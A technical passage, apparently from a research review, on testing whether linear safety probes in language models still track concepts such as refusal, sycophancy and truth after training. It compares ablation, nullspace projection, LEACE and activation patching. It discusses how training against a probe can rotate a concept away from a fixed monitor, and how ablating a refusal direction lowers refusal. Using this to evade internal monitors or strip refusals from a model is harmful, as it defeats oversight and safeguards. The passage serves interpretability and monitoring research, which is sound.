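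where δ is the true difference between the class means, T is the total variance within a class summed over all dimensions, and n is the number of examples per class. With 200 examples per class and a variance of 1 in each of 1,024 dimensions, this gives 0.78 when the means are 6 apart and only 0.28 when they are 2 apart. Nabi used the same prompts for both models, which cancels some of this sampling noise. A researcher who refits on new texts can't assume that it cancels, and should first measure the cosine between two independent fits to the original model.

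Training directly against a probe can move the direction further. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, when the researchers updated or retrained the probe after every training step, it ended up as much as 90 degrees from where it started. By the calculation above, if the first and last probes are 90 degrees apart, ablating the first would not change what the model reads along the last. Refitting alone may explain some of the rotation, but the loss also penalized each new version of the probe, which kept pushing the model to move the concept. Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness after every run, including those that kept the original probe fixed.

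Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found results that look more reassuring for reinforcement learning. They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on math or programming and tracked seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the evidence) and power-seeking. For each concept, they divided the distance between the class means after training by the distance before. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, left most of these distances close to their original values, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference answers, shrank several of them. The absolute correlations between changes in distance and changes in behavior ranged from 0.57 to 0.95.

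These ratios measure how far apart the classes are, not whether the direction between them has changed. A difference of means can turn by 63 degrees (a cosine of 0.45) and keep the same length, so the two studies are compatible. GRPO may leave a concept as distinct as before while changing the direction along which a probe detects it.

A high cosine between raw activations before and after training is a poor reason to skip refitting the direction. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activations kept a cosine above 0.96 with their original values throughout training. But when a sparse autoencoder split the same activations into features, the cosine between the lists of feature strengths fell as low as 0.557 in a deep layer. Activations often share a large common component, and if it doesn't change, the raw cosine can stay high even when smaller components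 that carry a concept have changed.

### When the fitting method decides the verdict

Even if the direction doesn't move during training, the test's result can depend on how the researcher found it. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, compared two ways of finding directions for refusal and sycophancy: difference of means and logistic regression. The post cites Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which Anthropic wrote that a feature's influence on behavior often shifted during the later stages of training.

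The post applies three tests to each direction. The direction *detects* the behavior if its readout classifies held-out examples, *steers* it if subtracting larger multiples of the direction reduces the behavior more, and *silences* it if ablation reduces the behavior. According to the post, every direction could detect, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and every direction could steer. Silencing gave mixed results:

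| Model and behavior | Ablating the difference of means | Ablating the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduces refusal | Reduces refusal |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Fails: refusal rises by 3 percentage points | Reduces refusal |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduces sycophancy | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails | Fails at three of four checkpoints |

The table also lists an AUROC of 0.49 for Mistral's difference-of-means direction, which is no better than guessing and conflicts with the claim that every direction detects the behavior. A direction that can't detect refusal would be expected to fail at silencing it. The clearest cases of a direction that detects a behavior but doesn't silence it are difference of means on Gemma-2 and logistic regression on Llama-3 sycophancy. In both cases, the other method's direction did silence the behavior. The post refers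 to four model families, but the table covers only three and includes sycophancy results only for Llama-3.

#### The covariance argument

When both classes have the same covariance Σ, the ideal classifier weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), as for logistic regression. These generally point along the difference of means only if the activations also vary equally in all directions. The post gives only equal covariance as the condition for a difference of means to be the best classifier, which is not enough. The post is still right that a property such as formality can dominate the difference of means if it varies a lot within each class and also happens to differ between the classes.

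Suppose that a model refuses according to the value along an axis g, and that harmful requests in the fitting data are also more formal, which shows up along a perpendicular axis c. On average, harmful requests are 1 higher than harmless ones along g and 3 higher along c. Within each class, the variance is 1 along g and 9 along c. The difference of means is (1, 3), which points mostly toward formality. The ideal logistic weights are (1/1, 3/9), which point mostly toward g. If harmless requests average zero on both axes, ablation has these effects on the refusal signal:

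| Harmful request, as (g, c) | g after ablating the difference of means | g after ablating the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary style, (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Formal style, (1, 3) | 0 | −0.8 |

For a request in an ordinary style, ablating the difference of means leaves 90 percent of the refusal signal, so the model keeps refusing, which is the failure the post describes. For a typical formal request, the same ablation removes the signal entirely, because ablating a difference of means always removes the difference between the class averages in the data used to compute it. The explanation therefore works only for test prompts in which harm and formality do not occur together. Running the ablation separately on formal and informal prompts would test this directly.

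The argument doesn't explain the Llama-3 sycophancy result, where the difference of means worked and logistic regression failed. Logistic regression may have failed because it can give weight to noise-canceling coordinates that the model's later layers don't use. Neither method is therefore a safe default.

#### The whitening remedy and its threshold

The post's remedy is to remove the direction along which activations vary most within each class, then whiten the remaining activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. The researcher then takes the difference of means again. In the example above, activations vary most along c, so removing it leaves only g. The cosine between the plain and whitened directions is then 0.32, a sign that formality dominated the plain version.

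The cosine was 0.54 on Gemma-2, where switching to the whitened direction turned a 3-point rise in refusal into a 17-point fall. It was only 0.12 on Mistral. On Llama-3, it was at least 0.92 for refusal, where whitening slightly weakened the effect, and 1.00 for sycophancy, where whitening changed nothing.

The post turns these results into a procedure to repeat at every checkpoint:

1. Fit the plain and whitened directions and compute their cosine.
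2. Use the plain direction if the cosine is at least 0.80, and the whitened one otherwise.
3. Ablate the chosen direction at every token and compute a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in how often the behavior occurs.
4. Accept the direction if the interval excludes zero on the expected side, and otherwise raise an alarm.

Over 22 combinations, the procedure found a working direction in all 17 cases where one existed, according to the post, and raised an alarm in the other five. But the threshold of 0.80 comes from the same data. No observed cosine fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that range would have led to the same choices. The perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well the procedure would work on a new model whose cosine is 0.7. The post gives its lowest confidence to the threshold transferring to other behaviors.

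The alarm is also too broad, because it signals that no linear direction at that layer suppresses the behavior when ablated, but the procedure has tested only one. In the Gemma-2 row, one direction fails while another at the same layer succeeds. The post acknowledges that other parts of the model may restore a signal after ablation removes it, which would make an influential direction appear to have no effect. An alarm is therefore a good reason to test more directions.

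### Why resemblance to the probe is a poor guide

A cosine measures how similar two directions are, so it cannot show which of them the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues ran into the same problem with their truth probe. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped little with the features the answer was most sensitive to.

The reason lies partly in how a feature contributes to a readout. If d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how strongly it is active, then

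w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

Ranking features by w·d_i, their alignment with the probe, ignores f_i. A feature can match the probe closely and contribute nothing because it is rarely active. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained a selection that took activity into account, and compared sets of 16 features, along with the whole direction, over five random seeds:

| What they ablated | Answers flipped |
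|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| Features selected by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| Features high on both the probe and sensitivity lists | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The amount each ablation removed from the activation doesn't explain the ranking. Ablating the most aligned features flipped half as many answers as ablating the features high on both lists, even though it removed more of the activation's length (13.9 percent versus 5.7 percent).

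Ranking by alignment also cannot show how training changed the model if the researcher keeps the probe and the autoencoder fixed. Neither w nor d_i changes during training, so the ranking stays the same. Only f_i and the effects of the ablations can differ after training.

Most of the flips were also from "True" to "False". In a test on 800 statements, with the model instructed to deceive, ablating 16 features high on both lists caused 86 such flips and only 4 in reverse. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features thus pushed the model toward answering "True", and ablating them did not make it honest. A flip rate counts both kinds of change equally, so a comparison across training should also record how many answers changed each way.

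This method needs an autoencoder that captures the information the probe uses. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating in code, the autoencoder preserved only 26 percent of the probe's margin. Ablating the features most aligned with that probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the autoencoder's reconstruction but almost none on the real activations.

They also found that "the logistic regression direction" can be ambiguous. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength. On the truth data, training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent at every strength they tried, but the 30 features with the most weight changed greatly. Their overlap with the unpenalized version's top 30 (shared features divided by all features on either list) fell from 0.62 with a weak penalty to 0.07 with a strong one. They avoided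 the problem by using a direction that has no such setting. A researcher who uses logistic regression should fix the penalty before training and keep it for every refit, because otherwise a change of settings could look like a change in the model.

### Choosing candidates without favoring a result

Neither accuracy nor alignment identifies the influential direction, but trying several directions and keeping the one with the largest measured effect exaggerates that effect. Suppose ten directions have no influence and each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will still show an apparent effect of about 4.6 points on average.

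Testing the chosen direction on new examples removes this bias. Tiwari and colleagues ranked their features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. On the held-out half, the advantage of features that ranked high on both lists over those that ranked high only on the probe list shrank to less than 4 percentage points.

The search also has to be equally thorough before and after training. Testing one direction on the original model and then picking the best of ten on the trained model will overstate the retained share, while searching widely only before training will understate it. The fairest comparison fixes the layers, texts, fitting methods and number of candidates in advance, and applies the same search to the original model, the rewarded model and the control run. The frozen direction involves no search after training, so its result belongs in the report even when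 a refitted direction has a larger effect.

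## Removing the direction and checking that the concept is gone

The simplest test of a chosen direction is to remove it while the model runs and see how the behavior changes. For a unit vector u, ablation replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (u·h)u.

With u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the readout is 2, so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a readout of 0. Every ablated activation has this same readout, so the component along u carries no information. Ablation doesn't change anything at right angles to u, which may include other copies of the concept. A researcher therefore has to check whether the remaining activation still contains the concept before drawing a conclusion about more than u.

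### Choosing the value to leave in place

Setting the readout to zero makes sense only if zero is a neutral value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from zero. Suppose the readout averages 9 for true statements and 7 for false ones. Zeroing it moves the average activation by 8, which is four times the gap between the classes, and gives the later layers a value they don't normally receive. The model's behavior might change for that reason alone.

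The mean-value variant puts a reference value m back:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + m·u.

With m = 8, the typical true or false statement moves by only 1. Marshall and colleagues set m to the average readout when the behavior is absent, which would be 7 here if the behavior were calling a statement true. In one recurrent language model, zeroing the refusal direction produced strings of meaningless characters, while using the mean value instead produced coherent text.

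The choice between setting the readout to zero and setting it to its average matters more when comparing a model before and after training. Training against a fixed probe can shift all activations along the probe's direction, as it did in *Alignment via Training Against Probes*. If the average readout goes from 0 to −3, zeroing it shifts the trained model's activations by an average of 3 along the direction, but doesn't shift the original model's average. The measured effect then comes from both removing the concept and undoing the shift. Setting each model's readout to its own average avoids this.

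### Layers, tokens, scores and controls

The standard example of directional ablation is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at every layer and at several token positions. Of the resulting directions, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a validation set without changing much else. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction lowered the refusal rate, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

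Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write it back. A developer who rewarded a readout at one layer may also want to ablate at that layer alone, but ablation can have little effect at the layer where the concept is easiest to read. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fine-tuned a small pretrained version of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, to track how deeply brackets are nested. A probe for nesting depth was most accurate at the last layer (99 percent), where ablating its direction removed 0.7 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy. Ablation four layers earlier removed 46 percent.

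Ties in probe accuracy between layers can also distort the result. In a smaller Mamba model, probes were perfect at two layers, but ablation lowered performance by 12 to 14 percent at one and had no effect at the other. Averaging over runs that happened to pick different layers would make the model look erratic, so Jiang uses the earliest layer where probe accuracy is within half a point of the best.

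The score should distinguish a change in the concept from general damage to the model. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as apologies, but gibberish also lacks those phrases, so they had a separate classifier judge whether each answer was harmful. For a yes-or-no concept such as truth, the difference in log-probability between the two answers is a more sensitive score than the answer itself, because it can change even when the answer stays the same.

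Ablating a random direction shows how much damage comes from disturbance alone, but a random direction usually accounts for less of the activations' variance than a probe's direction, so removing it disturbs the model less. Jiang corrects for this by drawing 10,000 random directions and keeping the 200 closest in variance to the probe's direction. Ablating these variance-matched directions reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4 percent, so variance alone could not explain the cases where ablating the probe's direction did more damage.

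The opposite problem arises when a researcher rescales every coordinate to equal variance before fitting the probe. Converting the weights back divides each one by its coordinate's standard deviation, so the resulting direction can point along coordinates that barely vary. In the pretrained Mamba model trained to track whether a count was odd or even, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and ablating it reduced performance by 0.02 percent. Jiang treats such a result as interpretable only if the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

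Even a successful ablation may leave much of the concept in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, and several components of refusal remained after ablation.

### Refitting the probe after ablation

To test directly whether ablation removes a concept, Jiang fits a new probe to the ablated activations. The main experiments use five kinds of four-layer network, with 128-dimensional activations, on three tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In S3, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, with six possible answers. In Dyck, it outputs the nesting depth of brackets. Jiang trained each network on each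 task from four random seeds, giving 15 combinations and 60 runs.

In 58 of the 60 runs, a new probe fitted after one direction was ablated was within 2 percentage points of the original probe's accuracy. Removing as many directions as the original probe had independent outputs didn't remove the concept either. A new probe can read any copy of the concept that the ablation left, as in the earlier model with two copies.

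A large drop in task accuracy is hard to interpret if the concept can still be read from other directions. On Dyck, ablating one direction removed close to a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, yet a refitted probe in the transformer still read the depth perfectly. The model relied on that direction, but because the depth information was still present, the result doesn't show that the model would fail without it. A drop near zero is ambiguous for the same reason. On Parity, a refitted probe in Mamba scored 0.988 after the ablation, compared with 0.987 before, so the model could have been using parity from the remaining directions.

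The sizes of the single-direction drops are less certain than the refit result. Jiang's main text reports drops of 0 to 4.9 percent on Parity and S3 for every architecture and sequence length, but an appendix gives averages of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer on Parity. A refitted probe recovers the concept in either case. If the appendix is right, though, single-direction ablation was a more sensitive test than the main text suggests.

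### Erasing a whole subspace

To make the concept unavailable, Jiang uses iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a linear probe to the activations at one layer.
2. Project its direction out of every activation.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and project out its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance, or until the number of removed directions reaches a preset limit.
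5. Remove all the collected directions while the model runs, and compare the damage with that from a random subspace of the same dimension.

If u₁, …, u_k are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the collected directions, the ablation in the last step is

h′ = h − (u₁·h)u₁ − … − (u_k·h)u_k.

Jiang measures the damage as a relative drop in accuracy, (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance). A Parity model that falls from 100 percent to 60 percent has a relative drop of 0.8, because chance is 50 percent.

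On Parity and S3, erasing the subspace produced relative drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 0.039. The table gives some of these results, along with two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity:

| Model and task | Chance | New probe after erasure | Relative drop, concept subspace | Relative drop, random subspace |
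|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, S3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, Parity | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, Parity | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Mamba, Parity | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Pretrained Pythia-160M, Parity | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Pretrained Mamba-130M, Parity | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The third column shows that erasure was often incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, at least some runs hit the limit of 100 directions before a probe's accuracy fell to chance. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, lost nearly all its accuracy on Parity while a new probe could still read parity 86 percent of the time. By the standard Jiang applies to single directions, that drop shows only that the model needed the removed directions, not that it needed parity.

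The pretrained models have 768-dimensional activations, and Jiang allowed the removal of up to 256 directions. Only 4 of 16 pretrained runs reached chance, and Jiang treats their performance drops as lower bounds on the drop from complete erasure. The results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity. On Dyck, removing a random subspace of 256 directions lowered Pythia's performance by 0.42, so much of the drop there came from removing a third of the layer's dimensions.

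Large drops on Parity and S3 are unsurprising because Jiang erased the correct answer itself, in most cases after the last of the four layers. If only a linear output stage follows, the model can't recover an answer that no linear probe can find. These experiments are therefore a good check that the erasure works, but they are weaker evidence about how it would perform on a concept such as truth, which a model may represent in the middle of the network without using.

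One Mamba run on Parity gave a different result. Erasure succeeded after 23 directions were removed, and a new probe scored 0.514, but the model's accuracy did not fall. Jiang takes this to mean that the model could still solve the task when parity was not linearly readable at that layer. This is odd for a last layer. One possible explanation is that the layer still encoded parity nonlinearly, in a form the output stage could use.

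### Amnesic probing and false alarms

Removing a property and measuring the change in behavior is an older idea. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used nullspace projection to remove properties from BERT, an early transformer, and then tested its word predictions. When the word was visible in the input, BERT predicted it with 94 percent accuracy. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech reduced this to 12 percent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 56 percent. A probe could detect the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy.

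Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check that they had removed only the intended property. They gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output stage. Accuracy recovered to 93 percent for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical dependencies, so removing the dependencies had also destroyed other useful information.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that, even under ideal conditions, ablating a probe's direction can lower a model's accuracy when the model never used the concept. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first for the concept and the second for the task, and the model uses only the task coordinate. The probe's training data contain positive examples at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and negative examples at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The concept coordinate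 alone separates the classes perfectly. But a probe that maximizes the distance from its boundary to the nearest example will point along (1, 1), because this increases the distance from 1 to about 1.41. Ablating that direction moves the example at (1, 1) to (0, 0), which erases its task signal and lowers the model's accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. When the concept and the task label were correlated in the data, nullspace projection eventually lowered the accuracy of a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used the concept. The random-direction control doesn't catch this error, because a random direction rarely lines up with the task signal. Better safeguards are balancing the data so that the concept doesn't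 predict the task and repeating the test on a model known not to use the concept.

### Erasure in one step

Nullspace projection removes many directions because each new probe finds another direction that predicts the same concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that removing so many is unnecessary. They proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, including the one logistic regression minimizes, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means are equal, always guessing the predictor's output at that shared mean therefore does at least as well as using the activations.

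LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Let μ be the overall mean, δ = μ₊ − μ₋ the difference between the class means, and s = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For a concept with two classes, the formula becomes

h′ = h − [s·(h − μ) / (s·δ)] δ.

The method measures the concept along s, the direction of an ideal linear classifier, but moves the activation along the difference of means. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the method reduces to ordinary ablation when the activations have zero mean and vary equally and independently in all directions.

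Ablating the difference of means makes the class means equal, so the refit check should succeed on the data and at the layer used to compute the direction. If the concept appears twice, as h = (y, y), ablating the first coordinate leaves the second, but ablating the difference-of-means direction, (1, 1)/√2, removes both. Jiang's directions came from logistic regression, and ablating those doesn't guarantee equal class means. Ablating a difference of means computed before training doesn't guarantee them after training or at another layer either.

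The guarantee applies to averages over the fitting data. In the earlier refusal example, harmful requests average (1, 3) and harmless ones (0, 0), where the first coordinate drives refusal and the second measures formality. If the classes are equally common, LEACE moves both averages to (0.5, 1.5). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently with variances of 1 and 9, so s points along (1, 1/3). A harmful request in an ordinary style, at (1, 0), differs from the overall mean by (0.5, −1.5), which is perpendicular to s. LEACE therefore leaves this request unchanged, with its full refusal signal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) accordingly distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each task category.

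The same paper warns that AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the two classes have equal means. Suppose that after erasure the readout is 0 for every false statement, +1 for 90 percent of true statements and −9 for the other 10 percent. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression can't use the readout to reduce its loss, but the AUROC is 0.9. A refit check should therefore report the AUROC along several directions as well as the new probe's loss.

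Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both erasure methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1 percent before any removal:

| Property removed | Nullspace projection | Random, same number of directions | LEACE | Random, same number of directions |
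|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With nullspace projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so we can't tell from those results whether BERT used those two. LEACE did more damage than random removal every time, but the drops were only 4 to 23 points. Nullspace projection needed 240 to 779 projections, compared with 12 to 45 for LEACE. A large drop after nullspace projection may therefore greatly exaggerate how much a model depends on a concept.

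Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted each layer's eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had changed, because erasers fitted to the original model might miss information about the concept that reappears. Removing information about parts of speech from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model increased its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have overstated the model's dependence on that information.

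### What linear erasure can miss

Making the class means equal does not remove nonlinear information. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, s and s·y, where s is +1 or −1 at random and y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Each number averages zero in both classes, so a linear probe can't read y, but multiplying the numbers gives y exactly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) explains hidden concepts with a product code of this kind. In its experiments on vision models, both ordinary projection and LEACE could leave information in the covariance of the activations, where a probe that multiplies pairs of coordinates could still read it.

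A remaining nonlinear trace of the concept matters most when erasure has little effect on behavior, because the model may still be using that trace. If behavior collapses and the controls rule out other damage, any remaining trace was not enough to sustain the behavior. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that behavior collapsed when LEACE was used to remove syntax from translation and parsing models, and concluded that most of the syntactic information the models used was linear. Jiang also found that nonlinear probes improved on linear ones by less than a point at the layers of interest, though those probes read the activations before erasure.

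Stronger erasure also removes more of the representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced some probes to nearly random accuracy on word representations, but the concept became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

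### Dependence on the direction and dependence on the concept

A developer who rewarded a readout along u needs to know whether the trained model's behavior depends on u. Ablating u alone is the right way to test this, even if a refitted probe can still read the concept afterwards. Jiang's criticism applies only when a researcher uses the result to claim that the model does or does not need the concept.

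Testing whether behavior depends on the concept in any linear form is a separate step that requires erasure. A researcher should fit the eraser separately to the original model, the rewarded model and the control run, because training may have moved the concept. With nullspace projection, the researcher should also remove the same number of directions from each model. If erasing the concept takes removing 30 directions from the original model and 90 from the trained one, removing 90 may do more damage even if both models depend on the concept equally. LEACE removes one direction for a two-class concept in every model, which makes the comparison easier.

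A model can fail the ablation test but pass the erasure test if its later layers have switched from one copy of truth to another. Ablating u then has a retained share of 0, while erasing truth has a retained share of 1. The reverse can happen if training has turned u into a signal for confident wording. In that case, ablating u may still change the answers while erasing truth changes nothing.

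## Replacing the direction's value with one from another input or checkpoint

Ablation sets the value along a direction to a constant. It can show that a model's answers depend on the direction, but not that high values lead to answers that fit a true statement and low values to answers that fit a false one. Patching tests this by giving the model a value from a different input. For a unit vector u, the patched activation is

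h′ = h + (u·h_source − u·h)u,

where h comes from the input the model is processing (the base) and h_source from another input (the source). The readout of h′ equals the source's readout, and everything perpendicular to u stays as it was in the base.

### A true statement's value in a false statement

Suppose the base input is "Lisbon is in Spain" and the source input is "Lisbon is in Portugal". Their activations at the last token are (2, 1) and (3, 4), and u = (0.6, 0.8). The readouts are 2 and 5, so the patch adds 3u = (1.8, 2.4) to the base activation. The result is (3.8, 3.4), which has a readout of 5.

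The model then reads a question about the statement. Because it processes text from left to right, the activation at the end of the statement is the same whichever question follows. If u carries truth, the patch should have these effects:

| Base | Source | Question | Normal answer | Predicted answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Is this true? | No | Yes |
| False | True | Is this false? | Yes | No |
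| True | False | Is this true? | Yes | No |
| True | Another true statement | Is this true? | Yes | Yes |

A direction that only makes "yes" more likely would pass the test in the first row but fail the one in the second. The last row is a check that the patch doesn't change answers when the truth value stays the same.

The size of the effect can be measured with B, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If B is −2 for the base and 2 for the source, and the patch raises the base to 1, it has closed three quarters of the gap. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that for small changes the effect on B is approximately

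(w·u)(u·Δ),

where Δ = h_source − h, and w is the gradient of B, meaning how much B changes per unit change in each coordinate of the activation. The factor u·Δ measures how differently the model writes the two statements along u. The factor w·u measures how strongly the later layers respond to u. A patch does nothing if either factor is zero.

In the example, Δ = (1, 3) and u·Δ = 3. If w = (−0.2, 1.4), then w·u = 1 and the patch raises B by 3. Replacing the whole activation raises B by w·Δ = 4, so the direction perpendicular to u contributes the remaining 1.

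### Combinations the model never produces

A value taken from another input lies in the range the model normally produces, while zero or the value after a large push along u may lie far outside it. But the patched activation as a whole can still be unnatural, because its component along u comes from one input and the rest from another.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r. If the source is at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the center and therefore outside the disc. They prove that some pair of inputs will cause this problem for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In language models, they found that three common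 kinds of intervention produced activations that were farther from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

The mismatch is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later layers. Otherwise it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. Real class-A inputs activate only the first or second unit. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B input raises the sum to 0.5, so the network assigns it to class A, but the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no real input activates. When the altered activation is moved to the nearest mixture of real class-A activations, the third unit drops to zero and the network no longer assigns the input to class A.

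Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from natural ones and testing it in several contexts, since a change that is harmless in one context can alter the answer in another. A comparison across training needs this distance for both models, because training may change how closely the value along u is tied to the rest of the activation. The same patch could then be natural in the original model and unnatural in the trained one.

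### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

The table of predicted answers is a small example of a general method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2020. A researcher first writes down an algorithm the model might be using. Here the algorithm has a variable T for whether the statement is true, and a rule that combines T with the question to give an answer. An interchange intervention sets T to its value for the source and makes the matching patch in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the two match under every replacement, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

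The researcher may not know which direction holds T. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it:

1. Choose a layer and the number of directions to look for.
2. Pick a base and a source, and compute the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Patch the network along the current directions and measure the log-probability of that answer.
4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to raise this log-probability, leaving the model's weights fixed.
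5. After training, measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

Testing a frozen direction needs no search, since the reward already fixed u. Distributed alignment search is useful for finding an independent candidate direction, especially when the frozen direction has lost its effect and the model may represent the concept elsewhere. But because it selects directions for their effect on the output, it may find one that produces the right answers in a way the model doesn't normally use.

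Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that when the search isn't limited to straight directions, some invertible map will match any network to any algorithm for a task the network solves, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table and supply whatever value the algorithm requires.

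The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They used Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do any task, and a task that involves completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. When the map was a small neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent. A linear map came close to that only in a fully trained model.

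This is a good reason to search only for linear directions, and doing so may miss little. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, as of August 2025 there was no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. But a linear search can also give misleading results.

### The dormant-pathway argument

Makelov and colleagues showed that a single direction can change the output as the concept predicts even if neither of its two parts could do so alone. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors. The model's activation along a differs between true and false statements, but the later layers ignore it, so w·a = 0. The later layers do respond to b, but its value is the same for both statements, so b·Δ = 0. Patching along either one has no effect. Now take the direction halfway between them, u = (a + b)/√2. Then

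u·Δ = (a·Δ)/√2 and w·u = (w·b)/√2,

so the effect of patching along u is

(w·u)(u·Δ) = ½(w·b)(a·Δ),

which can be large. The patch measures a difference along a and writes half of it along b, where the later layers respond to it.

Their toy network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so its output is x. The first coordinate has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero in normal runs. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the activation (3, 2, 1) and the output 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, even though the network normally carries x to the output through the third coordinate, which the patch didn't change.

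Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names. One search covered the hidden activations of an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. These activations have 3,072 dimensions, and the output matrix ignores at least 2,304 of them. The other search covered the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with values above 100 percent meaning that the preference reversed on average:

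| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
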